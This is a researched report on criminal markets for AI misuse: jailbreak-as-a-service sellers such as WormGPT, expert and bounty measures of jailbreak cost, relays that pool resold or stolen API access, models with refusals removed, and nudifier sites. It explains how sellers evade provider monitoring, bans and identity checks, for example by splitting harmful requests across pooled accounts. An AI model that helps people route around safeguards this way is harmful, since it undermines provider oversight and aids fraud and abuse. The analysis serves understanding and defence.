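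Xanthorox, which cost $300 a month, wrote clear, working code of a kind that mainstream chatbots refuse to write. But in some respects it did less than the model underneath it. It couldn't search the web, it knew nothing about fairly recent security flaws, and users could be banned under its terms for making phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Sancho and colleagues suggest that the developer left out web access because Google might have noticed a customer browsing malicious sites through its systems. The phishing ban may also have been meant to avoid Google's notice, or it may have been legal cover. In the buyer's sum, these gaps are part of q, the value lost to a poor result.

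### The first survey of the trade

The first systematic study of the trade, *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), collected 13,353 listings posted on nine underground marketplaces and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. Only 25 advertised malicious services built on language models. These listings came from 11 sellers and covered 14 services, priced from $5 to $199. The first appeared in April 2023, and the number of listings rose from two to 12 in July and August.

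The best-known service was WormGPT. Lin and colleagues found two cryptocurrency addresses that its seller used, which received 84 payments totaling $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023. The average payment was about $337, or roughly three months' subscription at the advertised €109 a month. The seller therefore had at most 84 paying customers through those addresses, a small business for a product that newspapers around the world had written about.

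Some of those customers may have received nothing. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, whose sellers promised on their websites to email access automatically once the payment cleared. The access never came, and other WormGPT buyers complained of the same thing on forums. Buyers cheated this way would find it hard to go to the police. Although WormGPT's revenue is good evidence of what people would pay for an unrestricted chatbot, it is therefore poor evidence of how many received one.

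Paid services also had free competitors. Lin and colleagues found 198 malicious chatbots on two public sites where anyone can publish an app built on a language model. On one site, the malicious chatbots averaged about 10,600 uses each, compared with about 3,800 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary apps. Most of the malicious chatbots were still available months after the researchers reported them.

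Of the nine paid services that Lin and colleagues had obtained, only four still worked in March 2024. Three stopped working when OpenAI retired the old models they ran on, and two when their websites went offline. Yet 24 of the 25 advertisements were still up, so counting them would have made the market look much healthier than it was.

### One name, many sellers

WormGPT's creator shut it down in 2023 after Brian Krebs revealed who he was, and blamed the publicity. Others have sold products under the name since.

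| Product sold as WormGPT | On sale from | What it ran on |
|---|---|---|
| The original | Mid-2023 | Reportedly GPT-J, an open-weight model |
| A forum seller's version | October 2024 | Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral |
| Another forum seller's version | February 2025 | Grok, hosted by xAI |
| "WormGPT 4" | September 2025 | Undisclosed |

The security company Cato Networks identified the Mixtral and Grok versions, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*. Only the Grok version clearly depended on a model that its maker hosted. The others used, or may have used, a model that the seller could have run privately. The brand therefore gives buyers almost no information about the product and defenders almost none about which company could shut it down.

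Most evidence about the trade since 2023 comes from security companies, which sell protection against the threats they describe. Sancho and colleagues' article, for example, mentions a Trend Micro filter for spotting malicious requests to chatbots. These companies have a reason to make the threat sound serious, so they are more convincing when they report that the trade's products don't work very well.

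In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, published in January 2026, Ciancaglini and Sancho found no home-grown models running on criminals' own infrastructure. Jailbreak-as-a-service was the dominant approach. New brands no longer appeared every week, and a handful of longer-lasting sellers had replaced them. One site that uses the WormGPT name claims to have raised more than $3 million from 147 investors for a new unrestricted model. The researchers doubted the figure and were still checking it.

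*Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (June 2026), by Rapid7, another security company, describes a less settled market. It found that many services were short-lived, deceptive or old products under new names, and it called some of them "scam-of-the-month" services. Both descriptions could be true if a few sellers last while many others come and go. Rapid7 also reports that entry-level access starts at a few dozen dollars and the most elaborate systems can cost thousands, though it warns that these prices change quickly. At the cheap end, criminals mostly use free tools or stolen access to ordinary chatbots.

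Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recorded prices for WormGPT 4 of $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for life. Lifetime access cost less than five monthly payments. This may have been an ordinary discount, or the seller may have doubted the product would last or had no intention of supporting it. The product's Telegram channel had 571 subscribers, presumably including journalists and researchers as well as customers. A free competitor claimed more than 500 registered users.

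Unit 42 classifies both as purpose-built malicious models, although it notes that WormGPT 4's developers won't say whether they trained a model or just jailbroke one. Ciancaglini and Sancho found that the free competitor relies on existing models, including Gemini and DeepSeek. Given what happened with Xanthorox, a claim to have built a criminal model deserves little trust unless someone has examined the product.

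### What the model's provider can do

A seller who depends on a hosted model must send customers' requests to the company that runs it. The company can look for the seller's jailbreak in those requests, close the accounts that send it, and train the model to resist it. A popular service is easier to spot because it sends the same hidden instructions with many requests. Popular CAPTCHA-solving software was also easier to spot.

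A developer's ability to cut off a jailbreak seller depends largely on who hosts the model, as the two forum versions of WormGPT show. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at Cato Networks, told The Record that xAI could in theory recognise the instructions in the Grok version and revoke the seller's access, though he expected a cat-and-mouse game. Mistral can't revoke access for a seller who runs his own copy of Mixtral, the model used in the other version.

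By February 2026, Google had disabled all the accounts and projects it had linked to Xanthorox, but Rapid7 reproduced the product's price list in June. A price list doesn't prove that the product still worked, as the 2023 advertisements showed. But a seller who uses several companies' models can lose access to one and stay in business, and can replace closed accounts with stolen access keys. Besides closing accounts, Microsoft has sued people it accused of selling illicit access to its AI services.

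Closing accounts and fixing jailbreaks are less effective if the seller can switch to another company's model the same day. The provider with the weakest safeguards then largely determines what sellers can offer, at least for tasks that any decent model can do.

A company can end a jailbreak service by accident. When OpenAI retired its old models in January 2024, it put three services out of business without having to find their jailbreaks.

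### How long experts need

A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of forbidden requests, so it is the kind a seller would most want. By December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had found one in every system it tested. With these jailbreaks, the models answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

The effort needed to jailbreak a system varied widely. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons. An expert got past the earlier system's safeguards in ten minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The later system required a new jailbreak and took over seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. The institute attributes such improvements to extra layers of protection, including filters, and to companies finding and fixing universal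 jailbreaks faster. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak.

The cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, lasted about as long. The institute's testers developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version fixed the weakness.

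Seven hours is a serious obstacle for an amateur, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer, but it is a much smaller obstacle for a business. If an expert's time cost $200 an hour (an invented figure), seven hours would bring F, the cost of finding the workaround, to $1,400. Ignoring running costs, 28 customers paying $50 each would cover that in a month.

Expert hours may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a computer does most of the searching, the total cost of the attack is a better measure.

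In July 2026, the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to jailbreak. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack in the test, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000.

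| Test | Requests | Effort or estimated cost | Universal jailbreak found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, earlier system, 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes | Yes |
| AI Security Institute, later system, 2024–25 | Biological | Over 7 hours | Yes |
| AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours | Yes |
| FAR.AI, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, July 2026 | Chemical, biological or cyber | Under $300 each | Yes |
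| FAR.AI, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Chemical, biological or cyber | Up to about $14,000 | No |

The $14,000 figure is a lower limit for the attacks that FAR.AI tried, and an expert with a better idea might succeed for less. At $50 a month, a seller would need 280 first-month subscriptions to recover that much, compared with six for a $300 jailbreak. The original WormGPT took in about $16,000 a month, so a successful seller could afford $14,000. But a seller has no reason to spend that much if customers would be just as happy with Gemini.

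### What the bounties measure

AI companies also pay outsiders to find jailbreaks. In 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in high-risk areas such as chemical and biological weapons. To test a prototype of its filters, Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions and asked them to find a jailbreak that would get all ten answered. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. This was partly because the prototype was so strict that it also refused more harmless requests than ordinary customers would have tolerated.

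Anthropic then opened a more usable version to the public in February 2025, in a challenge organised with help from HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for companies. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part, with more than 300,000 chat interactions between them. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, another used a nearly universal one, and the other two needed several jailbreaks.

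These results fit with Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which reports that the first filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. When hundreds of people make hundreds of thousands of attempts, some will succeed even at a rate that would be excellent if each attacker tried once, and a seller needs only one reliable jailbreak.

OpenAI has raised its rewards for jailbreaks. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to clear ten questions on biological and chemical safety, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several jailbreaks. In April 2026, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same top reward for clearing only five questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and private, and raised the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

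The increase suggests that OpenAI found these jailbreaks harder to find, more important to fix, or both. A bounty is less informative than the market price of a fake account because the defender sets it, so it shows what a company will pay to learn about a weakness rather than what the weakness cost to find. A large reward might also attract better attackers, who could make the safeguard appear weaker just as the company started taking it more seriously.

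Bounties may still draw skilled people away from the criminal market. At WormGPT's 2023 rate of about $16,000 a month, a seller would need just over three months to take in $50,000. Claiming the bounty is legal, and the finder has no customers to serve. OpenAI also gets a chance to fix the jailbreak before anyone sells it. But this bounty covers only jailbreaks that defeat OpenAI's biology safeguards, so someone who can only make a chatbot write scam emails can't claim it.

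### Phishing is an easier request

The bounties and most of the expert tests cover the requests that companies defend best. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a speaker who tests safeguards said that getting past one model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The AI Security Institute also found that the strength of safeguards varied by type of request, and noted that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

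A bounty hunter has to get detailed answers to a whole set of dangerous questions with a single jailbreak. Someone who wants a phishing email needs only one usable answer and can try another model if the first refuses. The $14,000 estimate for Claude Fable 5 is therefore of very little use for estimating the price of a scam email.

Companies could put more effort into blocking fraud, but the AI Security Institute suggests that harms are easier to defend against when the help they require has few legitimate uses. Few people have a legitimate need for detailed help making a virus more dangerous. But banks write to customers about suspicious payments every day, and a fraudster's imitation may use the same words, so a filter strict enough to stop the fraudster would also stop the bank's staff.

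A case from May 2026 shows how useful a jailbroken mainstream model can be to a fraudster, whether or not the fraudster paid a jailbreak seller for it. Security Boulevard's *Jailbroken Gemini AI Model Supercharged Russian-Speaker’s Fraud Campaign* (2026) describes an operation that Trend Micro researchers uncovered, in which a jailbroken Gemini model wrote the text for a Telegram channel. The researchers said one person could now automate work that used to require a team of writers, social media managers and programmers.

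The expert tests are more relevant to customers who want malicious code than to phishing customers, because the six hours that GPT-5.5 withstood concerned cyber requests. But many of these customers may be satisfied with fairly simple code. When Unit 42 asked WormGPT 4 for a program to lock the PDF files on a Windows computer, it produced a working script that Unit 42 called rudimentary. An uncensored model might serve such buyers just as well.

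Of the 212 paid and free products that Lin and colleagues studied, 93% could produce malicious code, 42% phishing emails and 17% scam websites. The study covered only cybercrime, so it can't show whether anyone was selling help with biological weapons. But it suggests that the criminals in this market mostly wanted outputs that companies still guard less heavily than help with biology.

For these customers, fixing jailbreaks one at a time achieves little, because the seller may find a replacement in only ten minutes. Closing accounts does more, because the seller has to replace them even when the next jailbreak is easy to find. Finding and fixing jailbreaks quickly is much more useful for biological requests to the best-defended models, where a replacement can take the seller hours of expert work or thousands of dollars.

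## Resold and stolen access to AI models

Account controls work best when each account belongs to one known customer. A ban then keeps out the person who broke the rules, and someone monitoring for misuse who sees a worrying question can check what else that customer has asked. Regional limits depend on customers being where their connections come from, and identity checks depend on the person who shows a passport being the one who uses the model. A relay service undermines all four controls because it puts many customers behind each account and can spread one customer's requests over many accounts.

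In spring 2026, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, investigated the trade for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Matt Lenhard published another investigation in July. According to Willison (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, Lenhard's main source was a Chinese-language forum thread. Both investigations mostly describe the trade in China, where Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their models.

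### Suppliers, relays and customers

A relay's customers connect their software to the relay's server and pay in yuan through an ordinary payment app. The relay forwards each request to the AI company as if the request were the relay's own. Qian found that hardly anyone runs the whole supply chain. Suppliers register accounts in bulk, or sell the phone numbers and payment cards that new accounts need. Relay operators pool the accounts and replace those that get banned. Their customers include individual programmers, companies, app developers and small resellers who buy access wholesale. If an AI company shuts down one relay, that relay's suppliers and customers can move to another.

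Starting a relay is cheap because free software, which also has legitimate uses, can spread requests across accounts. F, the cost of finding the workaround, is therefore small, as it is for humanizers, but a relay has to keep buying accounts.

The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of a Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude and other models. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) reports that China has tens of thousands of such businesses. The ten busiest relays that Lenhard tracks together receive 3.6 million visits a month, little more than half of what Undetectable AI received in November 2025. But visits probably understate the trade, because a programmer's software can use a relay all day without opening its website.

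### How relays undercut the official price

AI companies charge developers by the token, a fragment of text. Qian reports that relays usually charge one yuan for tokens that officially cost a dollar. At seven yuan to the dollar, this is about 14 cents, a discount of 86%. She gives a typical discount range of 70–90%.

Some offers are even cheaper. Lenhard's article, which skybrian quotes at length in a post of the same title, mentions $3,333 in Anthropic credit sold for 425 yuan. The article gives the rate as $0.13 per dollar of credit, but that figure seems to be in yuan. The credit cost about $61, or two cents per dollar. A seller charging that little must be getting the access almost free or not delivering what was promised.

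Chinese developers call the business "one fish, three meals" because a relay can make money from the same customer by reselling cheap access, cheating on what it delivers, and selling the customer's data.

Much of the cheap access comes from the AI companies' pricing. Suppliers collect the free credit given to new accounts, resell other people's unused quota, and exploit discounts for companies and universities. Relays also split a $200 monthly subscription among several people, because heavy use can yield far more tokens than $200 would buy at the per-token price. If one subscription yielded $2,000 worth of tokens (an invented figure), a relay selling them at one yuan per dollar's worth would take in about $286, a profit of $86 before its other costs. Stricter usage limits would raise c, the relay's cost of serving each customer, but would also restrict honest heavy users.

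Other access is stolen. Some suppliers pay with stolen cards, or use the service and then get the card company to reverse the charge. Others route requests through a business's poorly guarded support chatbot, so the business pays for them. A thief can also use a stolen API key, the secret code that lets software use a customer's account. Qian found it difficult to establish how much of the supply is stolen. Stolen keys are awkward for an AI company to deal with because banning the account punishes the customer whose key was stolen. Willison wants AI companies to let customers set a strict spending limit on each key, which would also make a stolen key less valuable to a relay.

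A relay can cheat by answering from a cheaper model than the customer chose, or by using more tokens than the task needs. Some of the waste may be accidental, because moving a customer between accounts loses the stored copy of earlier text, which the AI company would have processed for almost no charge.

The relay's server also handles every request and answer. A programmer's session may contain source code, long chains of reasoning and evidence of which solutions worked, all useful for training another model. Several Chinese developers say relays make their real profit from logs of these sessions and use low prices to attract customers. Qian could not verify that relays sell logs systematically, although collections of Claude's reasoning with no clear source do circulate online. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* warns that programmers who use a relay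 are sending proprietary code to a stranger with no obligation to protect it.

### Identity checks and the price of access

Qian argues that every control AI companies have added has created a business in evading it. The evidence is stronger for some controls than for others.

| Control | Business that evades it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Regional block | Relays with servers abroad | Sellers advertise openly |
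| Phone check | Sellers of foreign phone numbers | Price studies of similar checks in 2014 and 2025 |
| Ban on Chinese-owned companies, September 2025 | Shell companies abroad | Press reports |
| Photo ID and live selfie for some users, April 2026 | Fake IDs, and agents who recruit real people | Precedents and informal conversations |

She writes that agents travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people who will complete the live check. She attributes this to informal conversations and desk research, a caveat Tom's Hardware omits when it repeats the claim. She cites Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans users' irises, as a documented precedent. Black-market sellers offered scans from Cambodia and Kenya for less than $30.

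The same thing plausibly happens with Claude, but the check was only weeks old when Qian wrote, and Anthropic applied it selectively. She could still use Claude from mainland China, through a connection in Singapore, without triggering it. Many evaders never face the check, so they don't need much of an industry to beat it.

Nobody has published a series of relay prices like the one that showed Google's phone checks working, and the scattered figures available show no clear rise. An unsigned history of the trade by gogoduck912 says that sellers already charged one yuan per dollar in the first phase, in 2023, when it estimates there were more than 1,000 relay sites. Qian found the same rate in 2026. However, the history calls the old rate "now-mythical" and says that the doors are "now mostly shut", so its author apparently thinks access has become harder. A stable list price can also hide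 a rise in the real price if more customers now receive a cheaper model than they paid for.

Sellers' costs have probably risen. According to IANS, some resellers now create shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud service. This takes more money and effort than registering accounts with a batch of old email addresses, although one business contract may serve many more customers.

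Pooling limits how much an identity check adds to each customer's bill. Suppose a relay pays $30 for a verified identity and $200 for a subscription, and 20 customers share the account. If the account lasts a month, each customer's share is $11.50, including $1.50 for the identity. If Anthropic closes the account every week without a refund, the relay needs four accounts a month, and each share rises to $46. Most of the increase comes from losing the subscriptions. In this example, the identity check adds little cost by itself, but it makes each ban more expensive for the relay.

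Lenhard expects identity checks to move the abuse elsewhere, especially to businesses that build products on AI models. A relay operator who can no longer open accounts cheaply has more reason to look for a company's unguarded chatbot, and that company is then left with a large bill for the relay's usage.

### What relay customers receive

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the quality of relays. The team, mostly from the German research centre CISPA, searched code published with AI research papers for the addresses of unofficial services, then looked for other projects that used them. They found 17 services in code from 187 papers. Their performance tests covered only three of these services, although Qian and Tom's Hardware both report that the team audited all 17.

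Between September and December 2025, the researchers compared those three services with the official ones on eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, giving 24 combinations of service and model. They didn't test Claude. They tested accuracy and tried to identify each model by its "fingerprint", comparing its answers to set questions with those of known models.

Eleven of the 24 fingerprints did not match the advertised model. When the researchers tested the method on models they ran themselves, it reported a mismatch in 3% of cases where there was none. At that rate, false alarms would explain fewer than one of the 11.

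Four of the 11 don't look like fraud. They matched a model that officially costs more than the one ordered, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, and a seller trying to save money wouldn't make that swap. The other seven matched cheaper, older or less capable models. One service charged the full official price for GPT-5, but its answers resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

The fingerprints are a poor guide to how badly the services performed:

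| Model on sale | Test | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) | Fingerprint matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, all three services | Medical questions | About 47 | The model on sale |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one service | Competition mathematics | 40 | The model on sale |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner, one service | Competition mathematics | 39 | A DeepSeek model without the reasoning step |
| GPT-5, two services | Competition mathematics | 2–8 | GLM-4-9B |

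Qian cites the fall in scores on medical questions, from about 84% to 37%, as evidence of swapped models. But the fingerprint matched Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the sellers may have used the genuine model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money. By contrast, the "GPT-5" results in mathematics were much better than a model as small as GLM-4-9B should have achieved. The fingerprint test may have correctly detected a change but misidentified what the service was running.

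Price had no clear relationship with the drop in accuracy, though 24 combinations are too few to rule one out. Most prices were between about 0.6 and 1.1 times the official ones, far above those Qian describes. One service charged 9% more than the official price for every OpenAI and Google model tested, so its customers were presumably paying for access or convenience.

Economists call a market like this a market for lemons, after George Akerlof's 1970 paper. A month of the genuine model might be worth $50 to a programmer, and a month of a substitute $10. If half of all relays cheat and she can't tell which, she should pay no more than $30. An honest relay that spends $35 to serve her will leave the market, so a larger share of the remaining relays will be cheats, and she should then offer even less. In the buyer's calculation, fraud raises q, the value lost to a poor result, so it discourages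 customers without any effort from the AI company.

Sellers and customers have tried to restore some trust. Some websites compare relays' prices and uptime, and others test whether a relay is using the model it advertises. Some sellers use badges to claim that their models have passed verification, but customers can't easily check these claims, and a relay can switch models after passing. One relay directory runs a daily lottery for API keys and publishes cryptographic proof that the draw is fair, but relay customers get no such proof of which model answered them.

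They also have little chance of a refund. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues found, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the paper was finished.

The damage from a substituted model depends on how the customer uses its output. A programmer can run the code and see whether it works. A researcher who publishes results for "GPT-5" may never learn that another model produced them. A company that buys relay logs to copy Claude's abilities may end up copying a much weaker model.

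### Ordinary customers and dangerous ones

Most relay customers seem to want the ordinary model, at a lower price or in a country where its maker won't sell it. Qian describes professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. Large companies have also got around the regional rules, though not always through relays. Ant Group and ByteDance reportedly used overseas entities and cloud services (Chang, 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*). Neither group needs a jailbreak to get help with ordinary code.

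Some customers want answers for distillation, which means training one model on another's output. In February 2026, Anthropic linked about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or about 670 per account, which might not look unusual for a working programmer. In June, Anthropic accused entities affiliated with Alibaba of another large campaign, according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026). Qian objects that Anthropic and the White House treat pooled accounts as something a few AI labs designed for distillation, when those labs are only part of a much larger market.

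Customers who want help with crimes or weapons are probably a small minority, but nobody has counted them. They may include jailbreak sellers looking for accounts they wouldn't mind losing. Qian warns that a terrorist could use the same methods as a programmer in a blocked country, but she reports no such case.

Pooling would make such a person hard to notice. If a relay spreads its traffic evenly over 50 accounts and one customer asks 20 suspicious questions, most accounts will send none of them and few will send more than one. Each question will be mixed in with thousands of ordinary requests from other people. The AI company sees the relay's internet address rather than the customer's, and if it bans an account, the relay can send the customer's next question through another.

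Refusals and filters still work on pooled traffic, because they can judge a request without knowing who sent it. A relay customer who wants help with a biological weapon still needs a jailbreak. Pooling mainly weakens safeguards that depend on a customer's history, so it most helps people who can split a harmful project into innocent-looking questions.

AI companies can also look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic once used its monitoring system Clio to find a network of accounts that were producing spam with similarly structured prompts, and banned them. Qian thinks a carefully divided attack would be much harder to see. The relay may be easier to find than the dangerous customer, since one account might be used for dozens of unrelated programs in the same hour. The company can then close the whole pool of accounts without knowing which customer was dangerous.

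A relay operator can see each customer's full history and has a commercial reason to drop anyone whose requests keep getting accounts banned. Xanthorox may have banned phishing for a similar reason. But the risk of bans gives a relay operator a reason to stop only requests that the AI company is likely to notice.

Anthropic says it is expanding its detection systems and closing accounts that break its rules worldwide, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. OpenAI warns that it may suspend accounts that resell access in countries it doesn't serve. Qian says suppliers can help set up a new relay within hours of a ban. Anthropic has disclosed how many fraudulent accounts it linked to the three Chinese companies, but not how long the accounts lasted before it closed them. Their average lifetime would be a much better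 measure than their number of how much bans disrupt a relay.

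## Models with their refusals removed

An uncensored model is one whose refusals somebody has removed by changing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The change is permanent and present in every copy, and users can ask for what they want in plain words. A jailbreak changes only the input, so the refusals remain in place for everyone else. Customers of a jailbreak seller or a relay usually still depend on an AI company that can retrain its model or close the accounts they use, but someone who runs an uncensored model on his own computer does not. The original developer can't recall the copies or see what people ask them. Removing refusals is now cheap and takes little expertise.

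### How many there are and how often they comply

Most uncensored language models are on Hugging Face. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 model repositories there whose names or descriptions suggested that someone had weakened the safeguards. Together they had at least 43 million downloads, which was a small part of the site's traffic, since one ordinary Alibaba model had 38 million by itself. Downloads also overstate the number of users, because someone who runs a model on rented computers may download it again each time.

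Five of the 1,303 accounts supplied 60.6% of the downloads, and the top 20 supplied 85.8%. (The paper's abstract attributes the first figure to the top 5% of accounts, but its results show that the figure is for five accounts.) Most of the suppliers seem to be individuals or small teams.

Sokhansanj then put 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. Nearly all the requests were made without a jailbreak. On average, the unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests and the modified models with 80.0%. One poorly guarded model raised the unmodified average by complying with 39%, while the other four averaged about 14%. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as help with phishing, rose from almost nothing in the unmodified models to more than 75% in the modified ones. Small modified models sometimes complied as often as much larger ones.

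This test counted even partial help as compliance, whether or not the answer was correct, so an 80% rate doesn't show how often criminals would get instructions that work. The five unmodified models also can't include the originals of all 20 modified ones, so some of the difference in compliance could come from differences between the original models.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared altered models more closely with their originals by asking both 55 harmful questions. Among models whose makers had removed the refusals themselves, rather than merging or compressing existing uncensored models, the share of answers without a refusal rose from 13–21% in the originals to 68–78% in the altered models. The researchers identified refusals by searching for common phrases, so an evasive answer could count as compliance. Still, two teams using different questions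 found similar increases.

Estimates of the number of uncensored models depend heavily on what people count. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024. That label refers to one common method of removing refusals. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) and *IA sans censure (abliterated)* (Guézennec, 2026) give later figures based on similar labels.

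| Source | Date of count | What it includes | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without effective refusals, including base models and compressed copies | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories that match any of 18 search terms | 8,608 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Models with one label | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three labels | Over 6,500 |
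| Guézennec | September 2026 | Models with one label | 8,159 |

The oldest count, by Lin and colleagues, is the highest because it covers the most kinds of model. About three-quarters of the models they found are compressed copies, which need less memory, so one altered model can appear many times. The count also includes base models that never had refusal training. One of these, from Mistral, had almost 20 million downloads, but it isn't an uncensored model as defined here because nobody removed anything from it.

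The tenfold growth that NPR reported may likewise overstate the growth in uncensored models as a whole, because some people have probably switched to this method from others. It now accounts for more models on Hugging Face than the other methods do.

### What there is to sell

Since anyone can download these models for free, a seller has to charge for something else. Sellers mainly offer hosting, privacy and finished applications.

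Hosting matters most for the largest models. Models of the most common size in Sokhansanj's collection run on a good gaming computer, but the most capable open-weight models need much more expensive hardware. Abliteration, an American startup, removes most of the refusals from such models and sells online access to the modified versions. Customers therefore don't have to download huge files or manage specialised processors, according to Pixel Magazine's *Startup vende modelos de IA “desguardados” como serviço pronto a usar* (2026).

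Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* that the subscription costs $20 a month, about as much as a premium humanizer. Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*, describes a cheaper version that went on sale in October. That same week, researchers disclosed two major flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about seven in ten websites, which made a model that would help attack websites more valuable to criminals and to the people defending against them.

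The company's model still won't write text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm, and it can't make images or video, according to SUN MEDIA's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected that a US company was selling dangerous capabilities without any oversight.

The company's website promises "zero retention by default", meaning it doesn't keep customers' data unless they choose otherwise. Customers have to trust that promise, whereas someone who runs a model at home can disconnect from the internet. If the company keeps no records, it will also struggle to notice a customer who spreads a harmful project over many requests.

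Removing a model's refusals costs the seller little, and the workaround keeps working indefinitely, so the seller's main worries are the cost of running the model and competition from others who can do the same. This kind of hosting was rare until recently. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on a large service that offers access to many companies' models.

Finished applications were already more common. Lin and colleagues confirmed that 52 websites ran on uncensored models in 2025. Of these, 37 offered erotic role-play, ten offered help with hacking or malicious code, and some offered both. About seven in ten charged a subscription or sold credits, and the rest were free. Many also offered mainstream models. Nearly half used at least one free model in breach of a licence that forbids commercial use.

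One role-play service had more than 14,000 active users and charged between $19.99 and $99.99 a month. The researchers found 183 accounts whose owners mentioned paying at some point since September 2023. At the lowest price, 183 subscribers would bring in about $3,700 a month, and 14,000 would bring in about $280,000, so the service could have been a hobby or a substantial business. Its users had shared role-play prompts involving child sexual abuse. The service banned these prompts and had begun to remove them, but some users disguised new ones.

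Criminals have less reason to pay for an uncensored model when they can build their own. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings involving uncensored models on three underground forums. Twenty promoted applications, including WormGPT. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a private alternative, so the sellers were competing with free advice on the forums where they advertised.

### Fake-nude services

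The most heavily used services in this trade probably generate images. One kind, the nudifier, is a website or app that turns a photograph of a clothed person, usually a woman, into a fake nude. Hosted image generators are generally designed to refuse such requests. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) describes more than 200 nudifier services that are built on open-source models and that people with no technical skill can use within minutes. Sellers may not always need to remove refusals, because some image tools have few safeguards to begin with.

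Nudify sites have had large audiences for years. Fortune (2023) reported an estimated 24 million visitors in September 2023. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, identified 181 websites that together had more than 40 million unique visitors a month, including one with 9 million. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis and Shultz, 2026) reported more than 38 million visits to the biggest sites in October 2026. The three figures don't give a growth rate because they cover different groups of sites and one person can make several visits.

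In *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, Mantzarlis and Lakatos (2025) reviewed 85 sites and produced the best estimate of the websites' income, up to $36 million a year. That is at most $3 million a month, or about 7.5 cents per visitor if spread over 40 million monthly visitors, although the income and visitor figures come from different years and different sets of sites. Images cost as little as $1, so most visitors probably pay nothing.

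Free samples help explain this. When Mantzarlis and Shultz tested ten sites with an AI-generated picture of a person who doesn't exist, none rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude for free. The sites mostly relied on customers to confirm that the person in the photo had consented. The tests took place around the time an EU ban on such systems took effect.

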